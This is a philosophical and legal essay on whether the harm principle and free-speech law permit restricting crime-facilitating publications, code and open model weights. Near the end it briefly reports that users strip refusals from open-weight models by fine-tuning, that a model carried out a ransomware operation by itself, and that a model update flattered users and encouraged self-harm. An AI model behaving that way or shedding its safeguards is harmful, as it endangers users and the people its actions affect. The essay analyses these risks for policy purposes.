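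The developer of a general-purpose model has a much stronger case. The model is a product whose core function is to write letters and software and answer questions, so it is more like a car than a flamethrower. If the developer had trained it only to break into networks, it would be closer to the flamethrower, or a borderline case in which the state would have to prove criminal intent. An ordinary developer has no such intent and would not be criminally liable.

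That result does not depend on how much damage the model can do. Suppose one general-purpose model can help students cheat in exams and another can help someone start an epidemic. Both have a legitimate core function, so neither developer is normatively involved in the misuse. Feinberg's rules, however, would readily distinguish the two cases.

Baker's requirement of knowledge protects most publishers, but not all. The woman who posts bomb instructions after a reader has told her of his plan knowingly assists him. A developer who realises that some unknown user will probably do harm is harder to classify. Unlike the beggar's effect, the developer's is not inadvertent, but the developer does not know of any crime to assist. If realising that harm is probable is not enough for involvement, the state could act only under Baker's exception, by showing that the threatened harm was extraordinarily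 grave, as an epidemic would be, and that nothing short of the restriction would prevent it. Gravity therefore matters for Baker only above a very high threshold, whereas for Feinberg it matters at every level.

Feinberg would ask whether the harm was grave and likely enough to outweigh the publication's value to its readers and the publisher's interest in being free to publish it. He would also ask whether some regulation short of a ban would be enough. He would set no condition about the publisher's attitude to the crime. He differs most from Simester and von Hirsch over the general-purpose model that could help start an epidemic. He could allow a ban on its release if the risk was high enough, whereas they could not make the release a crime at any level of risk unless they changed their view of the product.

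### Can Feinberg meet the objection?

Feinberg has a good answer to the objection that he blames publishers for other people's crimes. The state can charge the developer with taking an unreasonable risk, which was the developer's own decision, rather than with causing the epidemic. Simester and von Hirsch accept that running an unreasonable risk can be wrong in itself. Ferzan, discussing a man who buys burglar's tools, complains that they give no guidance on which risks are unreasonable. Feinberg tries to provide that guidance with his rules about gravity, probability and value.

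They also explain why the manual's writer is more answerable than the paper mill that supplied its paper. A detailed manual may add a good deal to the risk and have few other uses. The mill added almost nothing to the risk, because the manual could have been printed on any other paper, and paper is enormously useful to everyone else. The same goes for the teacher who taught the bomber chemistry.

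But risk cannot be the whole test. Imagine that fanatics threaten to kill forty hostages if a certain novel appears. The harm is grave and nearly certain, and few novels are worth forty lives. If only the rules about risk applied, the novelist would be wrong to publish, and the case against her would grow stronger as the fanatics became more violent. Anyone prepared to kill could then decide what other people may print. Those rules leave out von Hirsch's requirement that harm be fairly imputed to the person blamed for it. The killings can't be fairly imputed to the novelist, because they are the killers' response to her book and she has no part in them.

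Feinberg could accept this, because he was never committed to deciding by risk alone. He described some of his maxims as "independent moral principles or rules of fairness", alongside the rules of risk, and counted the problem of imputing harms among the subjects of his first volume. The disagreement is therefore about which rule of fairness to add.

The bomber uses the manual to build his bomb, but the fanatics don't use the novel to kill, and the muggers don't use the beggar's cup to rob their victim. This difference doesn't depend on what the novelist or the manual-writer intended, or on a product's core function. A rule that held people answerable only for the risk that others might use what they supply to do harm would fully protect the novelist and the beggar, and would leave the manual-writer and the developer to Feinberg's weighing. It would not settle every case, because the pamphleteer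 supplies a grievance, and it is unclear whether anyone uses a grievance. For facilitation, though, it seems a better rule than the core-function test, which doesn't account for how much harm a useful product can do.

A second reply separates preventing harm from condemning people. In *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles*, Duff and Marshall (2014) point out that theorists usually fail to distinguish two reasons for making conduct a crime. Their "Harmful Conduct Principle" and "Harm Prevention Principle" closely resemble the harm-causation and harm-prevention readings of Mill. Duff and Marshall (2015) add that they do not favor one principle over the other, because lawmakers can justify criminal laws in different ways.

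A law that requires developers to test their models before release could rest on the second principle. It would not imply that a developer who releases a model shares in a later user's crime, just as Mill's register does not imply that a shopkeeper shares in a poisoning. But a developer who ignored the law would have done something wrong. Simester and von Hirsch could agree, since they hold that the state can create new moral duties, for example by solving a coordination problem. By the reasoning Ferzan applies to speeding, the penalty should fit the wrong of skipping the test, which is serious if the model is dangerous but does not amount to mass murder, even if a mass murderer later uses the model.

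This reply works better for duties of care than for bans. A developer with a duty to test a model can still release it, but a writer can comply with a ban on a manual only by not publishing it. Even if the manual is dangerous, nearly useless and plainly advice on committing a crime, Simester and von Hirsch's third step could still rule out the ban. They treat free expression as a limit on what the state may forbid, so no amount of risk would justify banning instructions that count as protected expression.

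## Does freedom of expression protect instructions and code that others can misuse?

In "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a government may never ban speech on the ground that it persuades people to do harm, but that it may ban a recipe for a weapon. If he was right, the writer of a weapons manual lacks the fixed protection that free expression gives to persuasion, and has to argue that the manual is worth the risk.

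### Reasons and means

Scanlon did not try to list the kinds of speech that deserve protection. He counted any act meant to convey a proposition or an attitude as an act of expression, and as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* observe, that includes some terrorist bombings. He asked instead which reasons a government may give for restricting expression. His "Millian Principle" excludes two kinds of harm from any such justification, even when the harm would not have happened without the speech:

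1. harm to people that consists in their coming to believe something false because of what they heard or read;
2. harm that people do afterwards, when the speech contributed only by leading them to think the harmful act "worth performing", or by making them more inclined to think so.

Under the second exclusion, the city cannot ban the pamphlet because it convinced a reader that landlords deserve a beating and he then attacked one. The city can still stop the pamphleteer from reading it through a loudspeaker at three in the morning, because the noise keeps people awake. The principle rules out only certain justifications for restricting speech, so it may protect an act from one law but not from another.

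Scanlon derived the principle from an account of legitimate government. He argued that a government is legitimate only if citizens can recognise its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. An autonomous person, in his sense, decides for herself what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. She can accept that the state will punish her for breaking the law, but she could not let it decide which arguments for breaking the law she may hear, because she needs to hear them to judge for herself whether to obey. The argument protects speakers only because listeners need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* therefore treats the principle as a constraint on how the state may justify its decisions rather than as a right.

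Scanlon then imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers an easy way for anyone to make nerve gas at home. He thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out or broadcasting the recipe, as well as from using the gas himself. The recipe helps people kill "by providing them with the means to do what they wanted to do anyway", rather than by persuading them that killing is worthwhile. Banning it leaves a citizen's judgement as independent as before, because the ban doesn't keep any argument about whether to kill people from her.

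This is close to the distinction between instigation and facilitation, and it gives the facilitator less protection. Scanlon thought ordinary ideas about legal responsibility support it. The MIT notes question this by asking whether we really think someone who advises a gang to rob a bank is less responsible than the getaway driver. Many people would blame the adviser more, especially if the robbery was his idea. But Scanlon's argument from autonomy depends on what citizens would lose if the state could silence the adviser, not on who is more to blame. They would lose much more if the state could silence everyone who argues for breaking a law.

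The notes raise a harder case, in which someone tells a robber that a particular bank has lax security. This gives the robber a reason to choose that bank and also helps him rob it. Publications often provide both reasons and means. A page that shows how easily people can make a weapon gives a legislator a reason to control the ingredients, and it gives a would-be killer what he needs. Whole texts therefore shouldn't be classified as one or the other. Scanlon's principle can handle such texts because it excludes certain justifications for restricting them, not the texts themselves. The state may count the killings that the page makes possible, but not those that it merely gives people a reason to commit. In practice, though, nobody could tell from the number of deaths how many were of each kind.

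Scanlon's principle does protect two people whom the rules about risk did not clearly protect. The fanatics who threaten to kill hostages if a novel appears would kill because the novel led them to think killing worthwhile, so a government that accepted the principle could not use their threat to justify a ban. The same reasoning protects the pamphleteer, and no one has to decide whether an attacker "uses" a grievance. Mill's speaker outside the corn-dealer's house is less secure, because Scanlon allowed the state to punish people who cause a panic, and a furious crowd may be no better at weighing reasons than a panicking one.

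Scanlon later decided that he had relied too heavily on autonomy. In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), he gave up the Millian Principle as a general limit on what governments may do. The principle would have prevented a state from restricting cigarette advertising on the ground that it persuades people to smoke, and he no longer accepted that result. He now treated autonomy as one value among several, and asked how a rule would affect the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders. Protection could then vary with the category of speech, with political argument protected more strongly than advertising. Scanlon's *Comment on Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Approach to Freedom of Speech* (2011) similarly describes a constitutional right to free speech as a limit on government policies that is needed to protect certain important values.

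The inventor gains nothing from the change, because bystanders have an overwhelming interest in not being gassed. The writer of an ordinary manual may gain something, because the interests of its audience, the engineers who need it, now count directly. Even in 1972, Scanlon thought the state could weigh the value of publications that supply means against other goods, and he did not say it should ban them all. His view therefore leaves the manual's writer in roughly the same position as Feinberg's does.

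### Publications with lawful and criminal uses

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Eugene Volokh defines the term as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that helps some of its audience commit a crime or similar harm more easily or safely, or get away with one. His sixteen kinds of example include bomb manuals, thrillers that describe a crime realistically, articles about security flaws in software, newspaper reports that name a witness, and drivers flashing their lights to warn others of a speed trap.

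Volokh assembles such a long list because a rule made for one item will apply to the rest. The publisher of a murder manual knows that some reader may use it to kill, and a computer scientist who publishes a security flaw knows that some reader may exploit it. If that knowledge is enough to remove protection from the publisher, it also removes protection from the scientist.

Volokh concludes that speech that facilitates crime may be more dangerous than speech that advocates it, except where a speaker urges people to commit a crime immediately. A criminal typically needs the desire to commit a crime, the knowledge and ability to do it, and either a belief that he will probably get away with it or indifference to being caught. Advocacy influences the desire, usually slowly and against opposing voices, whereas information can supply the knowledge at once.

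Most such information also has lawful uses. It can show householders which locks are worthless and voters which laws are easy to evade. Some readers are just curious. Volokh calls such information "dual-use", a term from arms control for products with both military and civilian purposes. Banning it would stop the lawful uses along with the criminal ones, as would banning the poisons in Mill's example.

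He would allow the law to restrict speech that substantially helps crime in only three situations:

1. The speaker tells a few people who he knows are likely to use the information criminally.
2. The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's computer passwords.
3. It could lead to extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

Volokh is confident about the first exception and more tentative about the others. He expects that the third would suppress some valuable speech and might encourage broader restrictions later, but he thinks extraordinary threats sometimes justify it.

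Under these rules, a conventional bomb manual with some honest readers is protected, but a manuscript on making a disease spread more easily may not be, however useful it is to vaccine makers. Like Baker, and unlike Feinberg, Volokh considers the severity of the possible harm only when it is extreme. Surprisingly, the first exception does not apply to the woman who posts bomb instructions after a reader has written to her about his plan, because she posts them for everyone. It would apply if she sent them to him privately, even though she would know no more about what he will do. This result is hard to accept when she could have called the police and waited, but it follows from Volokh's concern for her other readers, who have done nothing to lose access.

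He is also sceptical of rules that depend on the publisher's intention, because juries would often have to guess at it, and a publisher who wants to help criminals may print the same words as one who does not. Federal law nevertheless forbids people to distribute information about making explosives if they intend someone to use it for a violent federal crime, or if they give it to a particular person knowing that he plans to do so. A website operator pleaded guilty under this law in 2002. But a law of this kind does not cover people who post copies of a banned book to protest against censorship, because they have no criminal intention.

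Volokh notes that in 1990 a ban on a murder manual would have made its contents considerably harder to find, but by 2005 he could find copies with a simple web search. A more effective ban would have to cover anyone who knowingly distributes the material, or force internet companies to block it, which would burden many more innocent people. Mill's harm principle permits coercion only to prevent harm to others. If a determined bomber can find the text within minutes, a ban prevents very little harm, so the principle gives it little support.

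### Stopping publication in advance

American courts ask whether a restriction violates the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech", not whether it satisfies Mill's principle. Whether a restriction is constitutional therefore doesn't settle whether it prevents harm. The cases are still useful for thinking about the harm principle because judges have had to decide real disputes about instructions and code and give reasons for their decisions.

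Those courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court refused to let a state shut down a scandalous newspaper, though it suggested a government could stop the press from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against such bans. Justice White agreed with the result but suggested the government might still prosecute the newspapers afterwards. A court has to rely on a prediction when it bans publication in advance, but when it punishes a newspaper afterwards it can look at what was printed and sometimes at what happened next.

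In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a court to make an exception. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, and wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts disclosure of certain data about nuclear weapons, even if the data do not come from official files.

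The judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, since that would take the resources of a country, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to get one sooner. He thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, whose victims would lose that freedom along with their lives.

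This follows Feinberg's reasoning about gravity but includes very little about probability. Warren never had to estimate how much the article would raise the chance of a war, and comparing any chance of catastrophe with a definite loss of liberty will almost always favour a ban. In September 1979, another newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* printed the article two months later. No appeal court ruled on the injunction, so it is weak authority for later cases. The case also shows that even a ban a judge considers vital may last only until someone else publishes the information.

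### The murder manual

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) was a suit for damages after the harm, rather than an attempt to ban publication beforehand. A man hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled son so that he would inherit the money from the son's legal settlement. Perry murdered both of them and the son's nurse in 1993, following many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that he had bought from the mail-order publisher Paladin. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

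The trial court dismissed the case, relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A book that a killer studies at home long before the murder does not meet that test.

The federal appeal court for the Fourth Circuit reversed the decision. It held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime, but not detailed instructions to people preparing to commit murder. A person who helps a murderer can be liable whether he helps with a weapon or with words. For the purposes of the trial court's ruling, Paladin had admitted that it intended to help criminals, and the appeal court relied heavily on this. It also thought that a jury could infer such an intention from the book and the way Paladin marketed it. Paladin then settled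 with the families and withdrew the book, so the case never reached a jury verdict.

Perry's free choice therefore did not protect the publisher. The court treated Paladin as a possible accomplice, and the law of complicity has never required an accomplice to cause the crime. The decision also fits Scanlon's distinction, since the relatives complained that the manual gave Perry the means to kill, not that it persuaded him to do so. But we can learn little from it about a publisher who hopes that nobody will misuse the text. Few publishers will admit to intending murder, and most manuals are easier to defend than one written for hired killers.

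Volokh disputes part of the court's reasoning. He thinks most readers of *Hit Man* were probably curious or wanted vicarious thrills, so the book had some lawful value even if it was not very edifying. He also reports that the lawsuit made the book easier to get, because people with too little money to worry about a damages claim posted free copies online. Making publishers pay damages may do more to deter respectable publishers, who have assets to lose, than to keep the text from murderers.

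### When is code speech?

Unlike *Hit Man*, computer code is usually run rather than read. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. American export rules required a licence, which the government refused. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the source code was expression, because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. It expressed no view on object code, the version that a computer runs. According to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein publish. The opinion has no legal force, but people still cite it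 for the slogan "code is speech".

Two other appeals courts soon took up the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), which concerned a program for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit held that code can be speech when one programmer uses it to inform another, but not when a programmer is merely instructing a computer. Both courts chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires a restriction to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to burden speech no more than necessary. The Sixth Circuit sent its case back without deciding whether the export rules, which Bernstein had also challenged, passed this test. The Second Circuit applied the test and upheld the ban on the DVD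 program because the law targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed.

The Third Circuit took a different approach in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about printable guns. Judge Krause (2026) wrote the unanimous court's opinion, dated 12 February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that the police cannot trace because it has no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing such files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on memory sticks and cards.

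That November, New Jersey passed a law restricting digital files that someone can use to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. It is a crime to distribute them to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. A separate provision forbids unlicensed people to print guns. Since 2020, Defense Distributed has again offered the files online, but it screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

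The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, argued that the law violated the rights to bear arms and to free speech. After a long dispute between courts in Texas and New Jersey over which should hear the case, a New Jersey judge dismissed it, and the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. It rejected the claim about the right to bear arms because neither organisation had alleged that it or any of its members had tried to print a gun and been prevented. It also rejected the complaint that the law was too vague, holding that whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, even if the answer is sometimes difficult.

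The court distinguished whether the First Amendment covers an activity at all from whether it protects that activity against a particular law. Threats and libel fall outside the Amendment even though they may use words, and a law may still restrict covered speech if the government's interest is strong enough. The court held that the Amendment can cover code but that nobody may assume it does. It does not cover "purely functional code", which has no expressive purpose or use.

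Krause supported this by rejecting *Junger*'s comparison of code with music, arguing that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can make something happen that expresses nothing. Nor, in Krause's view, does code count as speech merely because it can convey information about itself. Krause used an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a constitutional right to rob one. Finally, Krause argued that if everything written in code were speech, laws against spreading computer viruses and ransomware would be suspect too.

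The organisations also argued that their files were information, and that the Supreme Court has treated sharing information as speech. Krause replied that the cases they cited were decided on other grounds, such as a state's attempt to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The opinion compares code with navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools although they are full of information. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit had likened an aeronautical chart to a compass but regarded a book about mushrooms as pure expression.

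To decide whether the First Amendment covers a particular piece of code, the Third Circuit told judges to consider:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

The court did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech. The organisations' complaint lumped many things together, including plain-text files about federal gun laws, which New Jersey had not restricted. The organisations asserted that all the files had scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain which ones fell under the law, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had invited the organisations to add these details, and they had declined. So New Jersey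 won without having to show that its law prevents shootings or that a milder law would not be enough.

The Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* calls the five-factor test a significant contribution to First Amendment doctrine. The test gives judges better questions than the slogan did, but no method for weighing the answers. For example, a judge applying it may find that a gun file is both a working part of a manufacturing process and a political statement that governments cannot control guns, with no guidance on which fact should prevail.

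In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed in August, Defense Distributed's lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. They argue that the Third Circuit considers function too early. Under *Junger*, a court first accepts that communicative code is speech, then considers what the code does when deciding whether the government may restrict it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the publisher must first show that the code is expressive, and if it cannot, the government never has to justify the law. The lawyers add that gun files do not run by themselves, because printing a gun also takes other software, a machine, materials and human judgement. They report that a federal judge in Florida adopted the five factors only two weeks after the decision, and denied temporary relief to another publisher whose complaint gave too little detail.

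The lawyers have a point about who bears the burden, because a small publisher who cannot afford to prepare a detailed complaint might lose a good case. But their rule would require the government to justify restricting any program that someone could learn from, which includes almost every program. New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition, but in September the justices asked for a response. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. At the beginning of December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

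### Are model weights speech?

None of these decisions concerned model weights. In a comment to the US government, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla relied on the older cases about source code to warn that courts might find that export controls on weights violate free speech. In response, Rozenshtein argues that developers have no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

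Rozenshtein argues mainly that people do not use weights to communicate with each other. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code for a tiny model, but even an expert could not say what its weights mean. Weights are mainly used to make a computer process what a user types, so he groups them with object code and places them outside the First Amendment's protection.

Kerr's argument is also a reply to the objection that weights are a means of communication because researchers study them to find out how models work. A locksmith can learn a great deal by taking a padlock apart, but selling padlocks is not speech. Rozenshtein considers another objection, that weights are like scientific data, such as the output of a seismograph, which can be just as unreadable. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything in the world.

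He allows two exceptions. First, a restriction on weights might prevent people from using a model at all. That could violate their rights, just as a ban on a video game would, even though the game's object code is not itself speech. But most users reach models through a company's servers and never need the weights. Second, someone might release weights mainly to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

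The Third Circuit's later test seems to favour Rozenshtein, though its result would vary between developers, even if they posted files in the same format. A company that posts the weights of a commercial model is mostly giving people something to run. A scientist who posts the weights of a small model alongside a paper, so that colleagues can check the results, has a better claim to be communicating with them.

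Those who want stronger protection start from what a language model produces. A user asks a question and reads the answer, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as authors. If officials restrict a model because they dislike the answers it can give, the restriction is based on content. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. On this view, it does not matter that nobody can read the model's weights. Nobody can read the grooves of a record either, but a state that banned records because of their lyrics would be restricting speech.

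The comparison with records fits only some restrictions. Volokh leaves open whether rules on source code restrict speech for its content, but he distinguishes danger that comes from running code, without any human reading it, from danger that comes from telling people something. The developer's model can create both kinds of danger. When it breaks into a hospital's network by itself, it does harm without informing anybody, and a rule aimed at that ability resembles the DVD rule that the Second Circuit upheld. When it explains to a user how to make a disease more contagious, the danger lies in what the user learns. A rule aimed at that ability is much closer to a ban on a manual, and the government should have to defend it as one. The government might succeed even under strict scrutiny, because preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest, but it would have to show that nothing less restrictive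 would work.

Rozenshtein therefore seems right that releasing weights is generally not speech, but his argument does not answer every First Amendment objection to restricting their release. A law that required a licence for any model able to discuss certain subjects would restrict what people can read, even if the licence was formally for a file of numbers. His answer that people can use a model on a company's servers instead is weaker here, because the company may refuse to let it discuss the same subjects.

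Vagle, writing in October 2026, called the constitutional position unclear and wanted any licensing scheme for models to include safeguards for speech. American law already requires such safeguards for film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to enforce a ban, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit objected that the export rules lacked such safeguards and gave officials too much discretion. If weights are not speech, the Constitution does not require these safeguards in a scheme for licensing their release. Mill's warning that governments easily abuse the power to prevent crime would still be a good reason to include them.

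The harm principle also protects conduct that the First Amendment does not cover. Suppose a court rules that the weights of a model for sorting photographs are not speech. Congress could then ban their release to shield an established company from competition without violating the First Amendment. Mill would object, because he thought that people who lose a fair competition have no claim to society's protection. Conversely, Volokh's test would usually protect a bomb manual, but Feinberg's rules might allow a state to ban it. Even if a court rules that weights are not speech, a government that accepts Mill's principle must still show that releasing them threatens to harm other people, and that restricting them would prevent enough of that harm to outweigh the disadvantages of the restriction.

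## Does releasing model weights cause harm or enable it?

If an intruder uses a model's released weights to break into a hospital's network, the developer who posted them supplied a tool for the break-in but did not carry it out. Some philosophers call this *enabling* harm, to distinguish it from doing harm, as the intruder does, and from allowing it, as a bystander might. A developer needs a strong reason to release a dangerous model if enabling harm is almost as hard to justify as doing it, while a government needs a strong reason to interfere if enabling harm is almost as easy to justify as allowing it.

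### Doing, enabling and allowing

The standard examples involve a cart, a hill and a man called Bill sitting at the bottom. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, discusses three of them from a book by the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland:

- Sue pushes the cart down the hill and it injures Bill. She does harm.
- The cart is already rolling. Sue could stop it by putting a rock in its way, but she doesn't, and it injures Bill. She allows harm.
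- The cart is rolling towards a rock that would stop it. Sue takes the rock away and the cart injures Bill. She enables harm.

Barry and Øverland sort these cases by asking whether Sue's part in the injury was something she did, and whether an unbroken causal process runs from her action to the injury. When she pushes the cart, both answers are yes, because energy passes from her to the cart and from the cart to Bill. When she leaves the cart alone, both answers are no. When she takes the rock away, she does something, but no unbroken process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

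The English philosopher Philippa Foot had already drawn a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Foot thought that people do harm when they start a harmful sequence of events or keep one going that would otherwise have stopped. They enable harm when they remove an obstacle that would have prevented it. Foot counted enabling as a way of allowing harm, even though the enabler acts.

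Woollard also treats enabling as a kind of allowing, but thinks it matters who owns the obstacle. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car will stop it. Bob drives the car away and the boulder kills Victor. If the car was Victor's, Woollard says Bob did harm. If it was Bob's own, he only enabled harm. If Bob had a snake bite and needed the car to reach a hospital, Woollard thinks he could take his own car but not Victor's. Barry (2019) replies in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* that Bob enables harm in both cases, and that taking Victor's car is worse because it also violates Victor's property rights.

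In these cases somebody removes a barrier, whereas a developer supplies something, which Barry also counts as enabling. His example is a rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its people. He thinks knowingly providing the means of harm is an especially troubling way to contribute to it. Most developers are easier to defend than the arms seller, who knows who the customer is and what he does with weapons.

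Woollard's view suggests an argument for the developer. While the weights stay private, the developer's secrecy helps to protect the hospital, much as Bob's parked car protects Victor from the boulder. The hospital has no claim on that secrecy, so ending it looks like Bob driving his own car away. But Bob had nothing to do with the boulder, whereas the developer built the model. A man who breeds a savage dog cannot defend letting it out by saying that he owns the kennel. The developer has a stronger defence than the dog's owner, mainly because a model usually attacks only when someone instructs it to.

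### Is enabling easier to justify than doing?

Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as doing harm. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett say it does, while Samuel Rickless says it only allows harm. Barry and Øverland place it between the two, as enabling harm. In their view, people must give up more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

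They base this ranking on what they call "giving rise to cost". If Sue pushes the cart or takes the rock away, Bill can complain that he would have been fine if she had stayed at home, which he can't say if she only watches. Enabling is therefore worse than allowing, but they think it is usually less bad than doing because people who do harm have more control over whether anyone gets hurt.

The hospital could make Bill's complaint against the developer if the intruder could not have carried out the attack without the model. The point about control is harder to apply. After the release, the developer has no say in whether anyone attacks the hospital. But it would be strange if developers owed less care because they gave up control, so the relevant control is what they had before the release.

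Rickless mainly argues that malice distorts our judgement. Suppose a firefighter has put a net under someone who is jumping from a burning building. Most of us call it killing if the jumper's enemy takes the net away, but not if the firefighter moves it to catch five other people. Rickless thinks we condemn the enemy for his motive and then misdescribe what he did. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers with a pair of cases in which the motive stays the same. In both, a man takes a net from under the jumper to save his wife, who is trapped in another building. This seems permissible if the net is his own and wrong if it belongs to the jumper. So malice can't fully explain our judgements, though these cases don't show how bad enabling is when nobody takes anything from the victim.

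Even philosophers who agree on most of this can disagree about a simple case. Suppose a runaway cart is about to hit your arm or leg, and you can save the limb only by moving a rock, which will let a different cart kill a stranger. Barry and Øverland think moving the rock is plainly wrong, but Woollard doesn't think that is at all obvious.

In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested what other people think. In one experiment, 240 Americans recruited online each read one version of a cart story. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John, who plays Sue's part, should compensate the injured man. The table gives the average ratings for three of the four versions.

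| What John did | He knew the danger and could easily have avoided causing it | He could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Took the rock away | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Failed to put a rock in the way | 4.27 | 2.63 |

People judged a knowing enabler almost as harshly as someone who knowingly pushed the cart, and an innocent enabler about as mildly as an innocent bystander. This suggests that calling someone an enabler tells us little until we also know what they knew and how much they would have had to give up to refrain. A developer usually knows that misuse is possible, like John in the middle column, but withholding a useful model may mean a large loss for the developer and its honest users. The experiment is also a limited guide to releases because only 30 people read each version, they were asked about compensation rather than prevention, and the cart, unlike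 a person who misuses a model, made no choice.

### What a release supplies

Releasing model weights ordinarily enables harm rather than causing it, because nobody is injured until a user decides to do harm with them. For the same reason, people compare the release to selling a tool or printing a manual, though in some ways it is more like lending a stranger a skilled assistant.

| | Selling a tool | Printing a manual | Lending an assistant | Releasing weights |
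|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user get? | Equipment | Knowledge | Skill and labour | Knowledge, skill and labour |
| Can it refuse a harmful request? | No | No | Yes | Until someone removes its safeguards |
| Can the supplier see who uses it? | Often | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Can the supplier take it back? | Rarely | No | Yes | No |
| Can users copy it cheaply? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A general-purpose model resembles a tool in one important way, which is that it has many uses and the user picks among them. But unlike a crowbar, a model can also tell its user how to carry out a crime. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that trained practitioners operated the older programs for testing computer security, which did a narrow range of predictable things. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to pursue a goal by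 taking actions, require much less skill from the user.

Like a manual, model weights spread by copying and reach people the publisher will never meet. But a manual's reader has to understand it and then do the work. Happe and colleagues compare building a hacking agent to teaching students how to hack. In this case the software is the student, so its user can benefit without learning the methods. They cite a ransomware operation, documented in July 2026, that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

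Releasing model weights is more like lending someone an assistant than publishing information, because the model supplies skill and labour. If you lent a stranger a locksmith, you could hardly say that you had only provided information. However, a locksmith who helps with a burglary has chosen to do so and can go to prison for it. Nobody can sensibly punish a model for doing the same work, so all the responsibility falls on the people involved.

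Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this gives limited protection once the weights are public, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Users can leave out any separate filter that checks requests. They can also remove refusals from the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. People have already made thousands of text models this way specifically to disable the safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

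When someone else removes a model's safeguards, that further choice distances the developer from the resulting harm less than it might seem to. One person can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone, so later users need no extra skill or effort. If a developer knows how routinely this happens, the safeguards are a weak reason to think the release is safe.

A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated a model that it ran on its own machines, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

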